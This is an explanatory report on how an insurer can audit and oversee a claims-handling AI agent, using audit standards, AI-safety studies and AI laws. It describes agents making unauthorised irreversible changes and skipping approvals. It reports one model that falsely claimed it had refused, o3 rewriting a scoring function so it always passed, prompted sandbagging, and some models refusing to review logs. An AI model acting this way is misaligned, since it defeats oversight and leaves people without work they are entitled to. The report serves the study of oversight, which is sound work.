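Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. When the reporters asked whether PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said that description was incorrect but declined to explain further. The reporters could not establish how many of the claims that went through the system were paid.

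PXDX was a matching list more than a decade old, very different from a modern agent. The case is relevant because every refusal letter carried a doctor's name, so an auditor who checked only for the second signature would have found one each time. Errors came to light through appeals, if at all. One patient, himself a physician, contested the refusal of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal.

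Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that reviewers who sign off without enough time, authority or expertise can't prevent failures but can still be blamed for them. They add that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, since long stretches without trouble make people complacent. The insurer's agent, with one severe error in 10,000, is very reliable in this sense.

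### Making the second reviewer an AI

If people are slow and get tired, another AI could do the reviewing instead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues outright that agents can serve every purpose of human code review at lower cost, and that pairing AI writers with human reviewers is unsustainable because the review queue grows with every gain in writing speed. The argument is hard to dispute on cost and stamina. An AI reviewer can look at all 5,000 decisions, and the flat catch rate in Anthropic's test suggests that it checks the last as carefully as the first.

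A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad decisions. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first one missed, both miss 6%. Of the insurer's 180 severe decisions a year, about 2 would get past both reviewers in the first case and 11 in the second. If both reviewers missed exactly the same decisions, 18 would get past them, as many as with one reviewer.

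Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the general relationship as

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. At ρ = 0 they are independent, and only the first term remains. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, the formula comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ, so the 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

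If the reviewer runs on a model similar to the agent's, testing it on errors from elsewhere may also understate its miss rate, because in use it has to catch the agent's own errors, which a similar model may be more likely to miss.

### How far AI reviewers share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. The first comparison covered 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

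Kim and colleagues' figure covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how common those questions are. The 60% in the worked example, by contrast, was the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one repeats. Kim and colleagues' figure would matter to an insurer that had two models calculate each payout and sent a claim to a person only when the amounts differed, because nobody would check a claim where both models gave the same wrong amount. It has no use when the models choose only between paying and refusing, because there is only one wrong answer and two mistaken models always agree on it.

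The study also found that models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing a more accurate model as the reviewer may therefore not make its errors more independent of the first model's.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A panel of k judges counts as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ at 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were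 unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority scored 72.0% and its best single member 71.8%. People disagree about many of these items, so a panel checking something more clear-cut, such as deductibles, might well do better.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a reviewer from a different model family, as is usually advised, made little difference to how often both models missed the same error. They tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answer. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than within a family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and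 it depended more on how often each model erred than on whether the two were related.

The same paper describes an easy check that needs no answer key. Each reviewer separately judges a statement and its opposite, such as "the policy covers this fire" and "the policy does not cover this fire". If both reviewers accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. The check misses cases where both reviewers accept only the false statement.

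### Same model or different model

Several experiments in 2026 compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 texts and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One Opus review plus one by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, found 85 (56.7%), which still left 65 undetected. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model.

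Review by a different model can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems and let each rewrite its own or the other's solutions without running them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% alone, and Codex GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. Codex's review lowered Claude's success rate to 82.8% because it broke more programs than it fixed. Claude's review raised Codex's rate to 89.7%, while Codex's review of its own work raised it to 84.5%. These reviewers rewrote the solutions, so the damage would be smaller at an insurer where a reviewer could only hold a claim for a person to decide.

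False alarms still take up staff time there. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers flagged more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family, the only reviewer that improved accuracy significantly. The 35% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 18 rejected answers. At that rate, a reviewer at the insurer would hold about 1,700 correct decisions a day, and checking them at three minutes each would occupy 12 people.

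Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra whether finished pieces of code were correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Outside checks helped. The researchers gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, and ran hidden tests on the code after each request. If the code failed, the agent learned only that something had failed and had one chance to repair it. This raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%.

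These results favour a capable reviewer over one that is merely different, and a reviewer with new information over one that rereads the same file. An AI that compares a refusal with the fire brigade's own report has a chance of noticing that the investigator's report in the file describes another house, while a second model that reads only the file has almost no chance. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* similarly recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and models with different training, and treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous case as a possible warning. How well AI audits an agent's whole log is a separate question from how well it approves single decisions.

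### Where four-eyes review still works

The evidence against second approval doesn't justify abandoning the practice, because most of it concerns people who approve too many things that matter too little. Hyrax reports that the same Claude Code users who approve 97% of single actions reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, but they suggest that people read requests when they are substantial and infrequent.

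For the insurer, that means reserving human approval for decisions that are large or hard to reverse. If a second person spends 20 minutes on each of the 50 large home claims a day, the work takes about 17 hours a day and needs two to three reviewers instead of 36. If all the severe errors are in those claims, as in the stratified sample, each reviewer sees one about every five working days instead of every 70. Refusals also need human approval, even though the insurer could in theory reverse them, because reversal usually depends on the customer objecting, and Cigna expected 95% not to.

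A reviewer can approve the small claims in batches, provided somebody has defined the batch. Cigna's doctors also approved in batches, so what the approver knows and can change has to be different here. A sensible batch might be the day's windscreen claims under €500 from repair shops already on the insurer's list, with a cap on the total. The approver sees the total and anything unusual, opens a few dozen claims at random, and can pull out single claims or stop the whole run. A person reviews any claim outside the definition separately.

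Zhong and colleagues built a comparable system for files, called YoloFS. It holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their combined effect, and interrupts the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, which can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. An insurer could hold its small payments until the evening in the same way.

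The agent also must not be able to get around the second approval. The wider principle is separation of duties, under which no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces the principle from accounting to the US government's catalogue of security controls, where it is control AC-5, and to recent guidance from Microsoft. That guidance cites financial firms where one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. Jing also quotes the main objection, which is that the principle works because a person cannot approve their own request, whereas agents can route requests through each other.

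The insurer therefore has to enforce the separation through permissions, because an agent told to seek approval may not do so. In 56 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, a model had failed to follow its user's explicit instructions. The payment program should accept a release only from an account that the claims agent can't use, create or give orders to, and two agents that share a login should count as one party. The insurer also needs a record that ties each approval to the exact payment that went out.

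An AI approver needs one more safeguard, because a review can fail without anyone noticing. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that calling a second model shows little unless the system can also show that the reviewer received all the material, gave a usable answer and came from a different provider. If the burned-house file is too long and the reviewer receives only the first half, the payment program should treat the claim as unapproved.

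Yu and colleagues recommend rotating human reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work, and taking a second look at any reviewer's long runs of approvals. They did not test either measure. In their data, people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, although the numbers of reviewers were small. Moving a tired reviewer from one agent's queue to another's may therefore change little, and a period of different work would probably help more.

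The insurer can also measure whether its reviewers are still reading by adding known bad decisions to the queue and counting how many they stop. Real severe errors are too rare for this test because each reviewer gets only one every 70 working days, but planting two a week for each reviewer would give them about a hundred chances a year. The planted cases must never reach a customer, and reviewers should know that the insurer uses them. How the insurer uses the results also matters. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

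## What can a periodic outside audit establish about an agent?

The insurer runs its own samples and second approvals, and it decides who sees the results. An outside auditor has less reason to make the claims department look good, but may spend only a few weeks a year at the company. The auditor has to base a conclusion about 1.8 million decisions on what they learn in those weeks.

### A report on one date or on a period

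An audit opinion can cover a single date or a period of time. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting, the opinion on those controls applies to a single date. The auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before that date, which can be less than a year. But an auditor who wants to rely on a control when checking the year's accounts needs evidence that it worked throughout the period for which they rely on it.

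The difference matters when a company repairs something during the year. The burst-pipe fault caused 300 wrongful refusals a day from 1 July. If the insurer installs a corrected version on 1 October, the agent has already refused 27,600 valid claims. Under AS 2201, an auditor giving an opinion as of 31 December does not need to test a control that the company has since replaced, provided the new one has run long enough to be tested. By the same logic, an auditor could correctly give the agent a clean opinion as of 31 December despite those refusals. A report on the whole year would have to account for the refusals from July to September.

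An insurer that buys its agent from a vendor faces the same choice when it reads the vendor's audit report. What auditors usually call a Type 1 report describes the vendor's controls and their design. According to the PCAOB, it provides no evidence that the controls worked. A Type 2 report adds tests over a stated period, their results and an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively. The insurer should also check which months the tests covered. If significant time has passed since those months, the insurer's own auditor has to ask whether management knows of any changes at the vendor.

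### Why auditors may test a program once

Auditors can use a short test of conventional software as evidence about a long period. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which AS 2201 replaced, gives the example of a company whose bank sends it a daily list of customer payments. A program credits each payment to the right account and lists any it can't match, and an employee follows up on the unmatched payments. The auditor tests the employee's work by repeating the follow-up for 25 daily lists, but tests the program by tracing only one item.

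The standard allows the small test because computer controls "operate in a systematic manner". The auditor in the example traces one payment, but also compares the dates on the program files with the date of the original installation and tests the company's controls over who can change the program. In another example, the auditor tries to make a purchasing program do several things it should prevent, such as paying the same invoice twice, and one attempt at each is enough.

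AS 2201 lets auditors carry such results over from year to year, a practice called benchmarking. Auditors need not repeat a test if the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work and they verify that the program hasn't changed since it was last tested. How soon they must establish a new baseline depends on the circumstances. Similarly, under the AUASB's Australian edition of the international standard ISA 330, auditors can expect an automated control to work consistently unless someone changes the application, including the tables and files it uses.

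A periodic audit makes good sense for a program that subtracts deductibles. If the program correctly turns a €2,000 loss with a €500 deductible into a payment of €1,500, it will do so again tomorrow. An auditor can test one claim for each rule and then concentrate on whether anyone has altered the program. With an agent, a correct result today is much weaker evidence about tomorrow, even if nobody has changed the software.

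### The same task with a different result

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likelier ones, so an agent that receives the same claim twice may act differently each time. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Shiven Khurdi of Northeastern University measured how often such variation makes one run harmless and another damaging. Nine models from six families worked on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer service and IT systems. Khurdi repeated each task at least eight times per model, for 2,128 runs in total. Every run started with a fresh copy of the database.

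After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state. A run counted as damaging if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task, but not if it had only got the task wrong. In some damaging runs the agent deleted data. In others it skipped a required approval, which Khurdi treats as irreversible because resetting the field afterwards does not supply the approval. The scoring used no language model.

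One task led to damage in every model family. The agent had to deal with a planned change to an IT system that needed an advisory board's approval, and the correct behaviour was to stop and wait. The last two columns below are calculated with the detection formula used for sampling, assuming that each model's true rate equals its observed rate.

| Model | Damaging runs | Chance that a single run is clean | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing damage |
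|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 25% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 63% | 7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 75% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |

The table doesn't reliably show which model is safest. The models ran on different providers' servers, and Khurdi saw damage rates vary by provider. There were also few runs, so the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's damage rate extends from 5% to 33%.

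No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs in 16. An auditor who runs each task only once can therefore miss damage. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development pool (the four models Khurdi used while building the test), a single run was clean 80% of the time on average.

That 80% is less certain than it looks, because Khurdi calibrated the tasks on the same four models and has incomplete records of the software versions used in those runs. For three models held back until the design was final, the figure was 57.5%, but it rests on only five combinations. Khurdi had set a minimum of eight in advance and so reports the result as underpowered. Giving more weight to the combinations with more damaging runs lowers it to 49.4%. On tasks like these, one clean run therefore misses an intermittent fault roughly half to four-fifths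 of the time.

The tasks were also unusual, because Khurdi wrote them to make damage fairly frequent but not certain. Otherwise there would have been little variation to measure. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents do intermittent damage in ordinary work. They also don't rule out tasks that fail every time. None of the five damaging combinations for the held-back models failed every time, but the true share among such combinations could still be as high as 45%.

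More capable models did damage on fewer tasks, from 7 of the 20 for the smallest model to 1 for each of the four most capable. The models also differed in training and family, so capability may not be the cause. The remaining damage was still intermittent. A single audit run of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, would have missed the problem on its one damaging task 84% of the time.

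Auditors can repeat a test, so Khurdi goes a little too far in concluding that task audits before deployment cannot certify agents that take actions. Eighteen runs would probably have exposed the fault in Claude Opus 4.6, and an auditor could put the burned-house file through the insurer's agent 18 times overnight. Repetition works for faults that frequent, but to show that the agent wrongly refuses such a claim less than once in 10,000 attempts, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs of that one file, and would then have to test the next kind of claim.

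Making the model always choose its most likely word should remove much of the variation. The experiment doesn't show how much would remain, because Khurdi used a single, moderately random setting throughout, on the grounds that companies deploy agents this way. A more predictable agent would be easier to audit, but it could still respond differently to two customers who describe the same leak in different words.

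### Damage reported as a refusal

In 12 of its 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused. An auditor reading the transcripts would have counted 12 safe refusals, because only a comparison of the database before and after revealed the changes.

Khurdi had expected other models to do the same, but the results counted against this by criteria Khurdi had set in advance. gpt-oss-120b openly reported the change in all 12 of its damaging runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 declared a refusal in only one of its four. False refusals may therefore occur mostly in one model family. This is only mildly reassuring for an auditor, who seldom knows beforehand whether the agent is prone to them.

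Automatic checks of the database can also miss damage if they look in too few places. The simulated company came with its own success tests, which for this task checked whether an incident had been reopened and whether the planned change still had the right status. The recorded results for this task include 58 damaging runs. The tests failed all 37 in which the agent changed the status, but passed the other 21, in which it left the status alone and altered something else, such as the description or the closing notes. An auditor who checks only that the insurer's agent paid the right amount could similarly miss that it had also changed the customer's address.

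### What changes between two audits

An auditor can tell from file dates whether someone has changed a conventional program. File dates are not enough for an agent, because someone may switch its model, reword its instructions or add a tool without changing the harness's files.

AS 2201 addresses part of this problem. It notes that a program for calculating interest depends on its table of rates, so an auditor can't rely on the program alone. An agent's instructions resemble that table, but the effects of changing them are much harder to predict. A wrong interest rate shifts every result by an amount an auditor can calculate. If a manager adds the sentence "Check carefully whether water damage is covered" to an agent's instructions, it might make no difference, or it might make the agent start refusing claims for burst pipes.

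New kinds of cases can also make an old test result unreliable, even when nobody has changed anything. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for files with only positive amounts, which stops being effective once negative amounts appear. Similarly, the insurer's agent will at some point receive its first claim for a home battery fire, possibly the week after the auditor leaves.

Restarting the count with each new version has a precedent in financial auditing. AUASB's standard has auditors consider controls separately when a company used substantially different ones at different times in the year. To do the same for an agent, the auditor would need a dated list of every model, set of instructions and tool, and log entries that identify which of them were in use. Zhao recommends these records for testing whether the deployed agent is the documented one.

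Auditing each version separately leaves a much smaller sample for each. If the insurer changes something every week, its 21,900 reviews a year come to about 420 per version. If reviewers find no severe error in those 420, the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate is 0.7%, compared with 0.014% for a full year of clean reviews of a single version. The insurer can pool versions if it has good reason to think that a change was trivial, but somebody has to decide which changes are trivial.

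### Two agents with the same audit record

An auditor may examine all the available evidence and still lack a fact they need. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) describes a hospital that tests a rule giving on-call clinicians temporary permission to export patient records. The stored tests show the right approvals and no violations. In one version of the story, the permissions expire before the next shift. In the other, a separately configured program keeps renewing some of them, and a later change sends more patients' records through the open sessions. The audit record is identical in both versions because it contains neither configuration.

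No way of reading that record can tell the two hospitals apart. Suppose an audit rule approves with probability p, rejects with probability q and declines to decide with probability r. Since it receives the same evidence in both cases, these probabilities are the same for both. Approval is the mistake at the harmful hospital and rejection is the mistake at the safe one. The two error rates add up to 1 − r, so

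the larger error rate ≥ (1 − r)/2

An auditor who declines to decide 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time about one of the two hospitals. More computing power or a cleverer auditor won't help, because the evidence doesn't contain the fact the auditor needs.

Behera and Payal built 272 simulated pairs of this kind, covering access permissions, scheduling and shared computer capacity. Each of nine automatic audit rules gave the same answer for both members of every pair. This result was guaranteed because the pairs were built to look identical, and the exercise does not show how often real audits encounter such pairs.

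The more useful experiment concerns how much evidence from after deployment it takes to tell safe from harmful. A monitor records whether each new case led to harm, separately for each group of people affected. It approves the agent only when it can be confident that every group's rate of harm is at or below 15%, and stops it when it can be confident that some group's rate is higher. Otherwise it stays undecided. After n outcomes for a group, the margin on either side of the observed rate is

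√(ln(2/αₙ)/(2n)), with αₙ = 0.05/(G × n(n + 1))

where G is the number of groups. The shrinking αₙ makes the margin wide enough for someone to look at the results after every case without raising the overall risk of a false conclusion above 5%. With two groups, the margin is about 26 percentage points after 100 outcomes in a group, 9.5 points after 1,000 and 3.4 points after 10,000.

Behera and Payal tested a monitor in 18 settings. The harm rates were 2.5, 5 or 10 points from the 15% threshold, the rarest group made up 2%, 10% or 50% of cases, and the monitor saw the outcomes of all cases or half of them. A setting passed if the monitor reliably recognised both the safe and the harmful agent and seldom approved the harmful one. Only 4 of the 18 passed within 20,000 cases, the quickest after 2,500. The settings with a 2% group failed because 20,000 cases include only about 400 from that group,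 and the margin at 400 is about 14 points, wider than any gap tested.

Part of this comes from the cautious formula. A different method that also allows repeated looks passed in 9 settings, the quickest after 1,000 cases. The simulation also assumes that cases are independent, that rates stay steady, and that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. The last assumption can easily fail. If the insurer learned of wrongful refusals only through appeals, it would miss every one that the customer didn't appeal.

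The insurer's agent settles 20,000 claims in four days. Checking whether those decisions were right would take eleven months at 60 reviews a day. Those reviews would serve to distinguish between error rates near 15%, but the insurer's severe errors occur in only 0.01% of decisions. An annual auditor can't do this work in a few weeks, so most of the evidence has to come from checks that run all year.

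### What Illinois requires of AI developers

The most explicit law on outside audits of AI is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, each must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have related laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

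The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. A central rule requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. Since the developer writes the framework, the auditor will partly be checking whether the company kept promises it chose to make.

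These audits cover the developers of frontier models, not the decisions that other companies make with the models. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, through a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. If the insurer's agent wrongly refused 180 house claims of €300,000 each, the total would be €54 million, far below that threshold and spread over 180 separate decisions in a year. The Act would not apply to the insurer anyway, because it doesn't train frontier models. The developer of the model inside its agent might have to undergo an audit, but the auditor could give an entirely favourable report without examining any of the insurer's claims.

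It is also unclear who will do the audits. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and for auditors who have employed or contracted experts in frontier-model safety. In a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to create one, a short time compared with the decades accountants have spent on standards for sampling.

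### What the EU requires of logs and oversight

The EU's AI Act applies more directly to everyday decisions because it places duties on deployers, who use AI systems, as well as on providers, who develop them or have them developed. Its rules on records and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. These include certain products and systems used for purposes listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

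| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | The design lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

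The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, postponed these duties. For the uses in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay was partly to give companies the necessary technical standards before the requirements apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

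The insurer may not have these duties. In the version adopted in 2024, the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Settling a claim for a burned house is a different activity, even though a mistake could be serious for the family.

Where the duties do apply, keeping logs for six months may not be enough for an annual audit. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year might find that the company has lawfully deleted the agent's logs from January to June. Other laws may require longer retention, particularly in finance, and a prudent company would keep logs at least until the auditor has finished. But an auditor who wants to report on a full year should arrange for the logs to be kept before the year begins.

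None of the four articles requires an outside audit of the agent's decisions or specifies how to establish that a log is trustworthy. A system can meet Article 12 with a log that its own harness writes and the company's administrators can edit. The articles do not require a second party to keep a matching record, or that later changes to the log be detectable.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 deals with logging by AI systems. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, from CEN and CENELEC, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In a survey of guidance as of September 2026, Zhao described logging guidance as still in preparation. Like Article 12, the documents open to inspection did not specify which records would settle a claim.

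Other drafts go further on some points. Zhao cites an IETF draft on agent authorization (the IETF develops technical standards for the internet) that requires audit records to make alterations detectable. But its minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested and not details such as the recipient of an email. An IETF draft also creates no legal duty.

### What outside auditors can still do well

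An outside auditor can test much of the system around the insurer's agent but can't certify that the agent decides correctly. A good part of that system is conventional software. If the payment program is supposed to reject any large payment that lacks a separate approval, the auditor can try to release one using the agent's login. One attempt is good evidence here, for the same reason it was for the purchasing program, and the auditor can then check that nobody has changed the rule. The auditor can also verify that, over a whole year, the insurer listed every change to the agent, tested each version repeatedly and showed its reviewers the planned number of known bad decisions.

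An outside auditor may also notice things that staff no longer see. AS 2201 recommends walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the accounts and questions the staff at each important step. Following a single refused claim through the insurer might reveal that the approver sees only the agent's one-line reason, or that some letters to customers go out through a system that nobody logs. The auditor wouldn't find either problem by sampling more claim files. Under the standard, auditors also vary their tests from year to year so that a company can't prepare for exactly the same questions.

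An outside auditor's independence gives these findings more weight, because the insurer's own reviewers may report to the manager who bought the agent. The Illinois Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the results. It also gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The protection is incomplete because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer may also insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which makes it harder for anyone else to retrace the work later.

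An outside report can also have consequences that an internal one lacks. Under AS 2201, an auditor must give an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness, unless the auditor was not free to do the necessary work. A material weakness means a reasonable possibility that controls will miss a material error in the accounts. The Illinois Act requires developers to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and to send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the secret information. The insurer would have no such duty, so its customers would learn of an auditor's findings only if the insurer or its regulator chose to publish them.

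## Can AI auditors read every record instead?

The insurer's own reviewers read 60 files a day, and an outside auditor may come for a few weeks a year. Software can check all 5,000 claims on the day the agent settles them, so a claim no longer has to be picked in a random sample to be checked. Some of this software applies fixed rules, while a newer approach has a language model read and judge each record.

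### Fixed rules and AI judges

A fixed rule checks fields in a record against a condition set in advance. The insurer might flag any payment above €10,000 that lacks a second approval, any repair invoice with two payments, and any refusal with no stated reason. Such rules cost almost nothing to run, and an auditor who reruns them gets identical results.

A rule can test only what the fields contain. When the agent mistakes a burst pipe for a flood, it enters "flood" as the reason for refusal, and the record passes the rule about missing reasons. Rules also miss conduct their author did not foresee. A slide deck from the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, mentions threshold splitting, in which a supplier breaks a large bill into small ones to stay below an approval limit. Four bills of €7,500 would all pass the insurer's €10,000 rule. To catch them, someone would have to anticipate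 the scheme and write a rule that adds up each supplier's payments over 30 days.

A language model can read the customer's letter, so if the letter describes a pipe that split under the sink, the model may detect that the refusal cites the wrong clause. It may also detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an email that sent a customer's medical records to a stranger during a €90 travel claim. But it is less reliable than a rule, and if it resembles the agent's own model, it may misread the clause in the same way.

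Even a model that reads every record can miss a failure if it reads them one at a time. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out that some failures become visible only when an auditor analyses several records together. A single €7,500 bill, for example, looks normal. They also report that simple ways of having an AI agent analyse the whole collection don't scale to large collections. The insurer therefore still needs rules that compare and add up records, even if a model reads each one.

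### How much misconduct AI auditors find

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a useful test of AI auditors. Its MALT dataset (METR, 2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Each transcript records one run, including the agent's actions and sometimes its reasoning. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest.

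Most of the labels concern two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the way a task is measured instead of doing the task. In one transcript, OpenAI's model o3 had to build a system that solved a programming problem, but it changed the scoring function so that it always passed. An insurer's agent rated on the number of claims it closes could do something similar by closing files it hadn't checked. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example so that testers underestimate a model's abilities.

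Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests a year later with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each auditor rates how suspicious a transcript looks, and the researchers choose the rating that counts as an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless transcripts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. METR's best monitors had caught 80–90% at the same false-positive rate.

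Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review any of the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they used METR's wording to keep the two studies comparable. An insurer whose AI auditor refused some files would have to count those files as unread.

The sandbagging result is the weaker of the two. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found none, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model delete any mention of that instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that these prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript. The auditors needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well. They detected reward hacking about as well without it, because cheating usually shows up in the code. An insurer that buys its agent from a vendor may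 never receive the reasoning.

METR found the 103 examples of real, unprompted reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some AI-assisted classification, so the collection is probably missing cheating that none of these methods detected. An auditor that catches nearly all of the labelled cases may therefore catch a smaller share of all the cheating that took place.

Also, MALT contains misconduct, whereas the insurer worries mainly about mistakes. An agent that refuses the burned-house claim because of a misfiled report isn't cheating or holding anything back. Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for users "in the wild", which is closer to commercial use. They conclude that the auditors they could test are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

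### 250 false alarms a day

Suppose the insurer's AI auditor catches 80% of severe wrongful decisions and wrongly flags 5% of all other decisions. The agent makes 5,000 decisions a day, so the auditor raises about 250 false alarms a day. Only one severe wrongful decision occurs every two days, so the auditor catches 0.4 a day on average, and staff have to review about 625 false alarms for each severe wrongful decision they find.

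In general, if a share p of decisions are severe, the auditor catches a share t of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p at 1 in 10,000, t at 80% and f at 5%, that is 0.16%. A higher catch rate barely helps. Even an auditor that caught every severe decision would raise 500 false alarms for each one. The false-positive rate matters far more:

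| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | False alarms per severe decision caught | Staff hours a day, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 625 | 42 |
| 1% | 50 | 125 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 13 | 0.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The table's lower rows are optimistic because they assume the catch rate stays at 80%. In practice, the insurer would raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, which would make the auditor miss more. METR sees significant room for improvement where users can accept very few false positives.

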